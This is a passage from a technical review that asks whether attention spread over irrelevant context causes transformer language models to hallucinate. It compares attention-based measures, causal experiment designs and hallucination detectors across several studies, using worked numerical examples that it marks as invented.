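At every depth, the ordinary transformer gave at least five times as much attention to the noise as to the answer, which is good evidence that attention spreads. But the answer and noise scores together total only 0.54 to 0.58 for the transformer and 0.28 to 0.41 for the differential model, so much of the attention must fall on other tokens, perhaps the sink and the question. Counting only answer and noise, precision is 0.05 to 0.16 for the transformer and at least 0.94 for the differential model.

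The table has no accompanying formula for the normalisation or description of which heads and position the scores come from. These omissions matter for the differential model because its weights can be zero or negative. Before normalisation, they sum to $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the learned factor on the second map. Negative weights can also cancel positive ones. If some irrelevant tokens had a combined weight of +0.10 and others −0.09, a plain sum would show noise of only 0.01, although the head would still be adding and subtracting irrelevant content. A score of 0.01 for this model may therefore not be comparable with 0.49 for an ordinary one.

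An answer score of 0.03 may also be better than it looks. If the answer sentence had 15 tokens and the context 4,000, evenly spread attention would give the sentence about 0.004, so 0.03 would be about eight times as much. The rise to 0.09 when the answer is at the end of the context, close to the question, could come partly from heads that attend to recent tokens regardless of content. A control run with an empty question, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, would show how much of the rise comes from those heads.

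The noise category also combines attention spread thinly over irrelevant text with attention drawn to competing sentences, because the distracting sentences about other cities have the same form as the answer. The table does not separate right answers from wrong ones. In contexts of 4,000 tokens, the same ordinary transformer always found the number when the context contained only one sentence of this form. With six of these sentences and two cities in the question, its accuracy was 55 percent. Retrieval can therefore be perfect even when the average attention score for the answer is low, and the errors appeared as competing sentences were added.

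### Evidence and distractors in a ranking model

In *Warranted Attention*, Yu and Ha (2026) measured attention to supporting sentences and to distractors separately. They used questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which annotators marked the sentences that support each answer. Their model was RoBERTa, an older transformer that reads in both directions and does not generate text. It received a question and up to eight candidate sentences and had to rank the supporting sentences above the rest. Some distractors were "hard" (easy to confuse with the evidence), and others were random.

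Without any intervention, an average supporting sentence received less attention than either kind of distractor. Yu and Ha then trained a version with a learned gate for each sentence, a number between 0.05 and 1 that multiplies the sentence's attention-weighted value vector:

$$h = \sum_j a_j\, g_j\, v_j.$$

The model does not rescale the products to sum to 1, so a low gate on one sentence does not increase the weight of the others. The last row of this table is the product of the averages in the two rows above it. This product is only a rough guide, because the attention and the gates come from separately trained models.

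| | Supporting sentence | Hard distractor | Random distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention without gates | 0.0129 | 0.0136 | 0.0194 |
| Average gate | 0.8882 | 0.5054 | 0.4665 |
| Product | 0.0115 | 0.0069 | 0.0091 |

The gates roughly halved the contribution of the distractors and barely changed that of the evidence. The ranking hardly changed. Across five training runs, the ranking score, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the best-placed supporting sentence, rose from 0.9111 to 0.9141, and the share of selected sentences that were unsupported fell from 22.7 to 22.2 percent. The score's standard deviation between runs of the ungated model was 0.0084, almost three times the gain. Yu and Ha measured gains of 0.0011 and 0.0005 in two further comparisons. Training also included a weak extra loss on the gates of pairs of sentences, so the ranking task alone may not have produced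 the gap between evidence and distractors.

The ungated model gave the least attention to the evidence but still ranked a supporting sentence first for 84 percent of questions, so attention along the measured path cannot have been the main basis for its ranking. Random distractors drew more attention than hard ones, the opposite of what competition for attention would produce, but the same pattern would appear if the random sentences were longer. Because the model ranks sentences instead of writing answers, none of these results directly tests hallucination.

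### Entropy as an alternative

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. An experimenter can compute it without an answer span, so it also works for prompts that do not contain the answer. But it depends only on the sizes of the weights, not on which tokens receive them. Swapping the weights of the answer and a distractor therefore changes the precision but leaves the entropy the same.

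The four invented heads below each attend to a sink, a one-token answer, a one-token distractor and 1,000 other tokens that share their weight equally.

| Head | Sink | Answer | Distractor | Other tokens | Entropy $H$ | Effective number of tokens, $e^{H}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the answer | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 4 |
| Prefers the distractor | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 4 |
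| Inactive | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 4 |
| Spreads widely | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 6.46 | 640 |

Entropy doesn't distinguish the head that attends to the answer from the one that attends to the distractor or the inactive one. Precision over all tokens identifies the successful head, but it is 0.05 for each of the others. Low precision with high entropy suggests diffuse leakage. Low precision with low entropy can mean either competition from the distractor or an inactive head, and only the weight on the attention sink can separate the two.

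The sink can also lower entropy enough to hide diffuse leakage. A head that gives 0.60 of its attention to the sink and spreads the other 0.40 evenly over 1,000 tokens has an entropy of 3.4, the same as if it attended evenly to about 31 tokens. If the sink is excluded, the effective number of tokens is 1,000. High entropy can occur without leakage. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a 125-token passage that is entirely relevant to the question has an entropy of 4.8 and a precision of 1.

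## What an attention weight says about the cause of an answer

Even a perfect measurement of attention precision would not show how much the answer depended on the tokens that received the attention. Yu and Ha's ranking model, for instance, usually ranked a supporting sentence first even though it gave such sentences less attention than distractors. The attention weight is only one factor in what a token adds to the answer, and information also travels through positions that the usual measurement ignores. A difficult question can also both lower attention precision and produce an error without one causing the other.

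### Weight and contribution

A token's contribution to the answer is its attention weight times its value. Let $u_y$ be the fixed direction with which the model computes the logit of an answer $y$. Through one head, token $j$ adds to that logit

$$c_j = a_j\,(u_y \cdot W_O W_V x_j).$$

The factor in brackets is the token's projected value, the amount the head would add to the logit if it gave the token all its attention. The formula ignores the final rescaling of the residual stream and whatever later layers do with the head's output. In this invented example, a head attends to three tokens:

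| Token | Weight | Projected value | Contribution to the right answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Answer | 0.05 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Rival name | 0.05 | −2 | −0.10 |

The sink has 18 times the answer token's weight but contributes less than a third as much. The answer token contributes more than the other two tokens together, although the head's precision of 0.05 makes it look as if the head missed the answer.

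Because the weights must sum to 1, attention on the sink still leaves less for the answer token. Moving 0.05 of attention from the sink to the answer token would raise the logit by $0.05 \times (6 - 0.1) = 0.295$. Moving the same amount from the rival would raise it by 0.40, because the rival was also lowering the logit. The harm from misplaced attention therefore depends on which tokens receive it.

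Attention sinks in trained models have small value vectors. According to *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the value vector at the sink is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) offered a similar explanation for why changing the very large weights on a separator token in BERT, an early transformer, did not affect the model's predictions.

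Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, proposed a measure that also accounts for the length and direction of the value. If $\tilde v_j = W_O W_V x_j$ is the value after projection and $o$ is the attention layer's output, a token's contribution weight is

$$a_j \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\cdot \cos(o,\tilde v_j).$$

These contributions sum to 1 over all heads and tokens, and a negative one means the token opposes the output. To test the measure, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by it and by three alternatives, including the plain attention weight. They then set the values of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, contribution weights were best at identifying the tokens that mattered, and plain attention weights were worst. Sinks do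 not explain this result, because the main tests never removed them. But the measure compares each value with the layer's output, not with the answer's logit, so a token can have a large contribution weight without making any particular answer more likely.

Attention weights give some evidence of which words influence an answer. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) compared words that strongly influenced a small Qwen model's predictions with other words on five benchmarks. The influential words received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention, and the others received at most 0.75 times. But suppressing the most-attended words without checking their effect was a poor way to remove distorting influences. Finding the harmful words required leaving out words one at a time and recording how the prediction changed.

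### The dispute of 2019

Researchers argued about how to interpret attention weights before large language models were common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer then computed a weighted average of these vectors and passed it to a classifier. The tasks included judging film reviews, detecting diabetes in hospital notes and answering questions about news articles.

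They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word, and the change in output after deleting the word. On film reviews from IMDb, the rank correlation with attention was about 0.37 for gradients and 0.30 for deletion. On the news questions, the correlations were only 0.20 and 0.16.

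Next they shuffled each text's weights 100 times, leaving the word vectors unchanged. The output often barely changed, even when one word had originally received much of the attention. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the learned ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01 in classification or 0.05 in question answering. For one negative film review, the learned weights emphasised "waste" and the adversarial weights emphasised "was", but the predicted score was 0.01 with both. In the diabetes task, however, moving the attention usually changed the prediction when a note did indicate diabetes, probably because a few words carried nearly all the evidence.

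Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace that finding another weighting that gives the same answer does not make the learned one uninformative. A classifier that reduces a 179-word review to one number can reach that number with many different weightings. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them.

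Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests. They replaced the learned weights with equal weights to see whether a task needed attention, and retrained the model from different random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. They also trained a whole adversarial model to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. In the last test, they gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this network too. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

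| Task | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple network, BiLSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

On three of the four tasks, the learned weights helped the simple network much more than the adversarial models' weights did, so they carried information about which words mattered. On two news-sorting tasks, equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones, which makes those tasks poor tests of attention. But the adversarial models matched the original predictions with substantially different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that this should worry anyone who treats an attention map as the only correct explanation of a prediction.

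Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, suggested a reason for the mismatch. In a BiLSTM, the vector for "was" also contains information from the surrounding words, possibly including "waste". An attention map labels that vector only as "was", so it doesn't show that the weight also applies to information from the context.

The same mixing occurs in transformers. But a BiLSTM passes information between words even without attention, which is partly why equal weights could work so well. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so the weights as a whole must matter. Because there are hundreds of heads, we can infer little from this about the importance of any one weight or average.

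Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested an average of this kind in text-generating transformers. They increased the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head, which raised the average attention on those tokens by 16 to 24 percent. Prediction did not improve in GPT-2 or a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and the effects in a third model roughly cancelled out. Two runs on a larger Llama model suggested some harm. The experiment has limited bearing on leakage because it moved attention to function words instead of an answer span. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens, but measured its effect on prediction at much longer distances.

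### Indirect paths

Attention weights at the final position don't show information that arrives through other tokens. Suppose that in an early layer, the question mark at the end of a prompt gives 0.60 of its attention to "Lando". In a later layer, the final position gives 0.50 to the question mark and only 0.02 to "Lando". If the values passed through unchanged, the indirect path would carry a weight of $0.50 \times 0.60 = 0.30$, fifteen times the direct one. Attention precision measured at the final position would be 0.02, and the 0.50 on the question mark would count as leakage even though the question mark's vector now contains the answer.

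*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to exclude such paths. In one experiment, they used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, and blocked attention from the answer position to the question in every layer. All other positions could still attend to the question. When the question came after the image, accuracy on 250 yes-or-no items fell from 0.588 to 0.532. Blocking a random span of text of the same size had almost no effect.

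Abhinandan and colleagues attribute the incomplete loss to relay tokens, which are positions between the question and the answer that copy the question's content in early layers and pass it on. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not isolate the relay path cleanly, and a broader intervention that also blocked the relay tokens gave less clear results. The small fall in accuracy is also a poor measure of how much the relays carried. If the right answers were evenly split between yes and no, guessing would score 0.50, so the model started only 0.088 above chance, and blocking the direct path removed about two thirds of that advantage. The experiment tested attention to a question, so it does not establish how much of a document's evidence travels indirectly.

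### An attention preference that changed no answers

A mechanism can also appear to direct attention to the evidence when it has no effect. In *Concept-Grounded Attention*, Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026) built a system that links words in retrieved passages to a graph of concepts and adds a learned bias to the attention scores between words whose concepts are connected. They tested it with flan-t5-small, a 77-million-parameter model, on 200 questions that require combining several facts.

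Duggal and colleagues found that pairs of tokens linked to concepts in the gold evidence received 2.76 times as much attention as pairs linked to distractors, whether the bias was on or off. The difference was therefore already present in the pretrained model. The average bias was only 0.002, while the attention scores had a standard deviation of 4.3, so the bias was far too weak to redirect attention, and no answer changed.

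Part of the preference came from position. Gold-linked words tend to be close together, and nearby tokens often attend to each other regardless of their content. Excluding pairs within the same concept lowered the ratio to 2.29, and matching the distances between words as well lowered it to 2.03. Making the bias 1,000 times larger changed 122 answers, but the F1 score fell from 0.188 to 0.157 and the ratio fell to 2.26.

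The ratio was above 1 for all 197 questions on which Duggal and colleagues could compute it, yet the model's answer exactly matched the correct one on only 13 percent of the full set. Attention can therefore favor the evidence even when the model often answers incorrectly. Some of these errors were not contextual hallucinations, because retrieval had missed about a third of the supporting passages. The ratio also measures attention among the input tokens, not from the position that produces the answer.

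### Confounding by difficulty

Lower attention precision on wrong answers could be a sign that leakage causes the errors. But obscurely worded questions may scatter attention and also cause errors in some other way, and correcting the attention would not fix those errors.

In this invented example, attention has no connection with errors among questions of the same difficulty:

| Questions | Number | Precision on every question | Right | Wrong |
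|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 0.60 | 90 | 10 |
| Hard | 100 | 0.20 | 40 | 60 |

Across all 200 questions, the average precision is 0.48 for right answers and 0.26 for wrong ones. The whole gap exists because hard questions make up a larger share of the wrong answers.

Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that the experimenter has measured. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) examined questions about whether a speaker believes a stated false claim. In all ten models tested, attention to the claim was higher on wrong answers. The difference was statistically significant in nine models, and remained significant in the same nine after adjusting for the number of tokens in the claim. Claim length therefore can't be the full explanation, but some claims may have been more familiar or more obviously false, which could have affected both the attention and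 the answer. Since attention to the claim was higher on wrong answers, we also shouldn't assume that more attention to the relevant words always helps.

### What each design can rule out

Stronger designs keep the question the same and change something themselves.

| Design | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison across questions | Chance, and differences that the experimenter measures and adjusts for | Unmeasured differences in difficulty |
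| Paired prompts | Differences between questions | Whether the changed text acted through attention weights or in another way |
| Attention knockout | Differences in the text or the model's parameters | Indirect paths, and damage from an unnatural internal state |
| Replacement of internal activity | The same differences, with less risk of an unnatural state | Whether weights or values mattered, unless the experimenter replaces only one of them |
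| Retraining | Random variation between training runs, if there are enough runs | Which of the many differences between the trained models mattered |

In a paired-prompt experiment, the model answers the same question with and without extra text. If the answer is right without the text and wrong with it, the text caused the error. But the text also changes the vectors at every later position, so a drop in attention precision may be a side effect rather than the cause of the error.

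Attention knockout sets chosen attention weights to zero without changing the prompt. Cutting attention to the evidence can show that a right answer depended on it. To support the leakage claim, cutting attention to irrelevant tokens would have to turn wrong answers into right ones. Even then, most of the freed attention may go elsewhere than the answer. In the earlier example, a head puts 0.60 of its attention on the sink, 0.12 on the answer span and 0.08 on a distractor. Blocking the distractor before softmax raises the answer span's share only to 0.13, while the sink's rises to 0.65.

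Replacement copies internal activity from one run of the model into another. Li, Khargonekar and Shen combined it with switching heads off in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026). Their prompts contained two symbols in varying numbers, and they measured how the counts shifted the model's preference between two answer tokens. They looked for heads whose removal weakened this effect and whose average outputs could restore it when copied between prompts with different counts. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, switching off sets of 1 to 12 heads removed 65.5 to 91.6 percent of the effect. This method identifies influential heads, but it does not identify their attention weights as the cause, because a head's output depends on both its weights and its values.

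Retraining shows whether a different kind of attention produces fewer errors, but it changes the parameters along with the attention. Duggal and colleagues demonstrated this problem by adding a second mechanism that attends directly to the concepts in the graph. Training it raised the F1 score from 0.188 to 0.221. When they trained and tested it with concepts from unrelated questions, the score still reached 0.213, so most of the gain came from the extra trainable parameters.

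Of these designs, replacing the attention weights alone is the strongest test of whether reducing the spread removes errors, followed by knockout and then paired prompts. Retraining is better for judging a whole architecture than for explaining its errors, and comparing across questions gives the weakest causal evidence. The most direct test would pair a prompt that the model answers correctly with one of the same length that contains a distractor and produces an error. The experimenter would copy only the attention weights, not the values, from the successful run into the failed one. If the answer became correct, the misplaced attention was a cause of the error. Copying weights from an unrelated prompt would provide a control, because some answers may change after any disturbance.

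## Observation: attention in right and wrong answers compared

Most published evidence comes from a weaker design than copying attention weights between runs. Researchers let a model answer as usual, sort its answers into right and wrong, and check whether its attention differed. This comparison can't establish a cause, but it can test the second part of the leakage claim, that attention precision is lower on wrong answers. Few of these studies measured attention precision. Most aimed to build detectors, programs that flag likely hallucinations from a model's internal signals, and used whatever feature of attention predicted errors well.

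### The lookback ratio

Chuang and colleagues built an influential early detector, Lookback Lens, in 2024. They suspected that a model hallucinates when it attends too little to the supplied text and too much to the words it has just written. Suppose the context has $N$ tokens and the model has already written $t-1$ tokens. For each head, they computed the average attention weight per token in each part, and from these the lookback ratio:

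$$A_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1} a_j, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}.$$

Llama-2-7B-Chat summarized 1,000 news articles and answered 2,655 questions from documents. GPT-4o, a larger model, judged about half of the summaries and two thirds of the answers correct, and marked the hallucinated stretches in the rest. People also checked 70 summaries and agreed with 97 percent of GPT-4o's judgments. Chuang and colleagues then trained a logistic regression on the ratios of all 1,024 heads. This formula gives each input a weight and turns the total into a probability.

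They scored the detector by AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct stretch of text above a randomly chosen hallucinated one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In one version of the test, they gave the detector the start and end of each marked stretch. In the other, they gave it chunks of eight tokens, some of which mixed correct and hallucinated text.

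| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, marked stretches | AUROC, eight-token chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Answers | 0.912 | 0.871 |
| Answers | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.661 |
| Summaries | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.853 |
| Summaries | Answers | 0.820 | 0.660 |

Attention therefore differs between correct and hallucinated text, although much of the signal is specific to the task when the boundaries are unknown. The signal also appears outside attention, since a detector trained on the residual stream at layer 28 scored 0.914 on marked stretches of answers and 0.833 on marked stretches of summaries.

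The lookback ratio has little to do with leakage onto irrelevant context, because it doesn't depend on which context tokens receive the attention. In the invented example below, a head can attend to 1,000 context tokens and 20 tokens of the model's own output. The context includes a one-token answer and a one-token distractor. The last column gives the divergence from uniform attention, $\ln T - H$, where $T$ is the number of visible tokens and $H$ is the entropy. It is 0 when attention is even and rises as attention becomes more concentrated.

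| Head | Attention on answer | On distractor | On other context | On own output | Lookback ratio | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the answer | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.074 | 4.2 |
| Diffuse leakage | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.074 | 0.6 |
| Competition | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.074 | 4.2 |
| Neglects the context | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.007 | 2.8 |

The lookback ratio changes only when the head neglects the context. Divergence and entropy both detect diffuse leakage but not competition. Attention on the answer is the only measure that falls in all three failures (neglect, diffuse leakage and competition).

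The attention sink makes the ratio even harder to interpret. The first token of the input counts as context, so a head that puts most of its attention there has a high ratio even if it extracts no information from the context. The regression can also give a head a negative weight. A high AUROC therefore doesn't imply that heads in general attended less to the context while the model was hallucinating.

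### Detection with another model's attention

A model's attention can even predict errors in text that other models wrote. In *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, Ogasa and Arase (2025) used RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 responses from six models, including GPT-4, in which annotators marked the hallucinated words. They gave each prompt and response to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and recorded its attention among the tokens of the response. Llama only read the finished text, so its attention can't have caused the errors.

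For every token and head, they computed three features:

- the average attention that the token receives from later tokens
- the entropy of that incoming attention, which is low if only a few later tokens attend to it
- the entropy of the token's own attention to earlier tokens of the response.

Each entropy was divided by its maximum possible value to correct for the number of tokens in view. A small transformer then used the features to label each token as hallucinated or not. The table compares its F1 scores with those of Lookback Lens and of Llama-3 fine-tuned to mark the hallucinated text directly.

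| Detector | Question answering | Descriptions of businesses from data | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three attention features | 0.563 | 0.553 | 0.427 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3 | 0.597 | 0.504 | 0.416 |
| Lookback Lens, eight-token chunks | 0.205 | 0.006 | 0.000 |

In one summary, the model wrote that United States national parks would be free on April 18–19 and 25–26, although the article mentioned only one free weekend. The attention detector marked the dates, but the fine-tuned model missed them. Lookback Lens did badly because it labelled nearly everything as correct. This is consistent with its high AUROC, which measures ranking and doesn't depend on the classification threshold. In this comparison, it also had to rely on the attention of a model that hadn't written the text.

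Ogasa and Arase expected balanced attention in correct text and attention biased towards a few tokens in hallucinations, which is nearly the opposite of the leakage claim. Their F1 scores don't show which view is right, because the classifier can treat either high or low values of a feature as a sign of hallucination. The two entropy features measure how widely attention is spread, but only within the response, so they can't detect leakage onto irrelevant source text. When Ogasa and Arase scaled the attention weights by the length of the value vectors, adding the entropies to the average incoming attention raised F1 only from 0.540 to 0.552 on the business descriptions and from 0.409 to 0.445 on the summaries. The gain was larger for question answering, from 0.459 to 0.556.

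In the question-answering test, 92 percent of the 6,263 hallucinated tokens belonged to baseless additions, such as details that the passages never mentioned. These additions weren't failures to read an answer in the source. Only 501 tokens contradicted the passages. The detector with plain attention weights found 74 percent of the baseless tokens but 4 percent of the contradictory ones, so it missed nearly all the question-answering errors that leakage could most plausibly explain. On the business descriptions, where about half of the hallucinated tokens contradicted the data, it found 65 percent of the obvious contradictions.

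### Errors that contradict the input

*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) separates two kinds of error before testing detectors. An extrinsic hallucination has no support in the model's training data, such as an invented description of an animal that doesn't exist. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input or goes beyond it. If a passage gives Google's founding year as 2001, the answer "1998" is an intrinsic hallucination even though it is true.

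They adapted RAUQ, a method that combines the model's probability for each token with attention. For token $t$ with probability $p_t$, the confidence in one layer is

$$c_t = \alpha p_t + (1-\alpha)\, a_t\, c_{t-1}.$$

In the original method, $a_t$ is the attention from token $t$ to the previous token. This attention tends to drop in a few heads when the model is making an error. Hajji and colleagues tried replacing $a_t$ with the average attention to the input tokens, reasoning that a model that attends little to its input is more likely to contradict it.

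Across six open models, the versions that averaged attention over the input or over all earlier tokens detected intrinsic hallucinations best. For extrinsic ones, the best method was semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. On passages that contradict themselves, Qwen-2.5-7B gave these results:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.469 |
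| Perplexity, from token probabilities alone | 0.504 |
| RAUQ with attention to the previous token | 0.709 |
| RAUQ with average attention to the input | 0.722 |

Using attention to the whole input instead of the previous token raised AUROC by only 0.013, so these figures give little reason to think that attention to the evidence was decisive. The average attention to $m$ input tokens can't exceed $1/m$. With 500 tokens, that is at most 0.002, too small to change $c_t$ much unless $p_t$ is also tiny, so it's unclear how much of the 0.722 comes from attention at all. Hajji and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ to give the highest AUROC on their main benchmarks, including this one, which favors RAUQ over methods without such a setting.

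Two of their three intrinsic benchmarks can't test leakage because they have no answer span for attention to leak from. In one, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and in the other it contradicts itself, so the right response to every question is to decline. The third uses passages that state an answer contrary to real-world fact, as in the Google example. Errors there may come from attention missing the stated answer, but the model may equally well attend to that answer and still give the one it learned in training.

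Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, looked for the point at which that preference takes over. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system supplies documents to the model, and concentrated on hallucinations that occur even though the documents contain sufficient evidence. In each layer of a Llama model, they computed two scores for every token of the response. The external context score takes the context tokens that receive the most attention and measures how similar their final vectors are, on average, to the final vector of the response token. The parametric knowledge score measures how much the feed-forward part changes the model's prediction. They then added up both scores from the first layer to layer $l$ and calculated the parametric share:

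$$\text{CR}_l = \frac{\sum_{k\le l} \text{PS}_k}{\sum_{k\le l}(\text{PS}_k + \text{ES}_k)},$$

where PS is the parametric score and ES the context score, both normalized. Hallucinated and factual tokens had almost the same share in early layers, then diverged sharply in the middle and late ones. Shi and colleagues concluded that attention selects the relevant context less well in those layers, which allows stored knowledge to dominate.

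The parametric share can't establish this by itself, because it can rise without any change in attention. If PS in a layer goes from 0.3 to 0.5 while ES stays at 0.5, that layer's share rises from 0.375 to 0.5. The context score can also miss attention that spreads thinly over many tokens, because it depends on which tokens rank highest, not on how much attention they receive. If the top tenth of context tokens went from receiving 0.80 of a head's attention to receiving 0.15, the score wouldn't change as long as the same tokens ranked highest. The evidence fits a conflict between the context and stored knowledge better than attention lost to irrelevant text.

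Shi and colleagues also changed the attention in the layers where the two groups diverged. They raised the weights of tokens whose value vectors resembled those of the most-attended tokens and lowered the others. On six question-answering datasets, a score for following the context rose by 1.3 to 14.2 points. The method scored highest on four of the datasets and slightly below another method on each of the other two. This experiment provides more than a correlation, but the change favored tokens that resembled those already receiving attention, whether or not they stated the answer. It could also have increased the total size of the attention layer's output relative to the feed-forward part. The improvement therefore doesn't show that a loss of attention precision caused the original errors.

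### Attention to distractors

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested a model on simple arithmetic problems with misleading text added. One problem said "you have a cat and a dog", and the added text gave a 46 percent probability that the animals had certain weights. The numbers looked relevant but had no bearing on the correct answer. Lee and colleagues measured how much attention Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a four-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning, gave to the added text while producing its answer. The attention was substantially higher when the answer was wrong.

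This observation comes closest to supporting the leakage claim, because the added text was irrelevant. But it supports competition more than diffuse leakage, since the misleading numbers resembled the material of the problem. Lee and colleagues plotted the difference but gave no numerical effect size. They tested only one small model on arithmetic, where the right answer must be calculated rather than found in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that the same difference would appear on factual questions.

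The timing also doesn't establish whether the extra attention causes the mistake or results from it. A reasoning model has to attend to the 46 percent to copy it into a calculation, so the extra attention may follow from a mistaken plan to use that number.

Lee and colleagues also measured how distractors affected accuracy on a wider set of tasks. On MuSiQue, where each question requires combining several passages, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 87.3 without a distractor, 85.0 with a random document and 37.4 with a distractor written to mislead. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 80.0 without a distractor to 69.0 with a random document and 67.2 with the misleading text. The distractor's resemblance to the question greatly affected Gemini's score but barely changed DeepSeek's, so the balance between competition and other effects of added text seems to depend on the model.

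Models can also pay the same or more attention to the relevant material when they are wrong. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* found that the stated claim got more attention on wrong answers. It measured attention from the last prompt token, so the difference existed before the model began its answer. However, it averaged over every head and layer, which can hide what the few retrieval heads did. *Same Attention, Different Truths*, a paper from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, found no statistically significant difference between the attention four vision-language models gave to the image when naming real objects and when naming invented ones.

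### Attention further from uniform on wrong answers

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) reported that attention was further from uniform on wrong answers, the opposite of what we should see if diffuse leakage were the usual cause of errors. He measured the divergence from uniform attention, $\ln T - H$, for every head in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, averaged it over the tokens of each answer, and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the answer was correct.

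| Dataset | Task | AUROC across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions | 0.89–0.91 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions without documents | 0.84–0.85 |
| HotpotQA | Questions with supporting documents | 0.78–0.80 |
| GSM8K | Word problems in mathematics | 0.77–0.95 |

He also compared the distribution of divergence values directly. Wrong answers had higher values at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles, with the widest gap at the 99th, so very concentrated attention was more common when the model was wrong.

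This counts against diffuse leakage as a general account of errors, but the measure doesn't control for length. Suppose a head always attends to the equivalent of 10 tokens. Its divergence rises from $\ln(50/10) = 1.6$ when 50 tokens are visible to $\ln(100/10) = 2.3$ when 100 are. Longer answers were more often wrong. In pairs of one right and one wrong TriviaQA answer from Llama-3.2-3B, the wrong answer was longer about 64 percent of the time. Prompts for wrong answers also tended to be slightly longer. Length could therefore have raised the divergence on wrong answers even if attention was no more selective in absolute terms.

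van Dijk tested length as a separate predictor, but he did not divide the divergence by $\ln T$ or include length in the regression. Length alone predicted correctness much less well than the attention features did, so it can't account for the detector's whole performance. It could still account for part of the difference in the distributions. The choice matters in practice. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of how reasoning models learn, tokens with high raw entropy appeared to gather information from more distant text, whereas dividing the entropy by its maximum gave a different pattern.

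High divergence, like low entropy, can come from heads that attend mostly to the attention sink, as retrieval heads did when models invented answers in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. Of van Dijk's datasets, only HotpotQA supplied documents, so most of his results concern questions without them. His comparison of distributions also doesn't show that attention was more concentrated in wrong answers to document-based questions.

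Attention partly predicted correctness even before the model began its answer. With Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, attention among the prompt tokens alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for attention from the answer tokens. Differences in question difficulty could explain this result. Van Dijk treats the divergence as a predictive signal and makes no causal claim.

*Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help* (2026) offers some support for a link between spread-out attention and not having the answer. It tracked attention entropy in 274 samples in which a reasoning model eventually answered correctly. Entropy stayed high until the model first reached a correct intermediate answer, then dropped sharply. Because the comparison is within each sample, differences between questions can't explain the drop. But every sample ended in a right answer, so the drop may occur whenever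 a model settles on an answer, including a wrong one. The drop may also come from restating the answer, which requires attention to only a few tokens.

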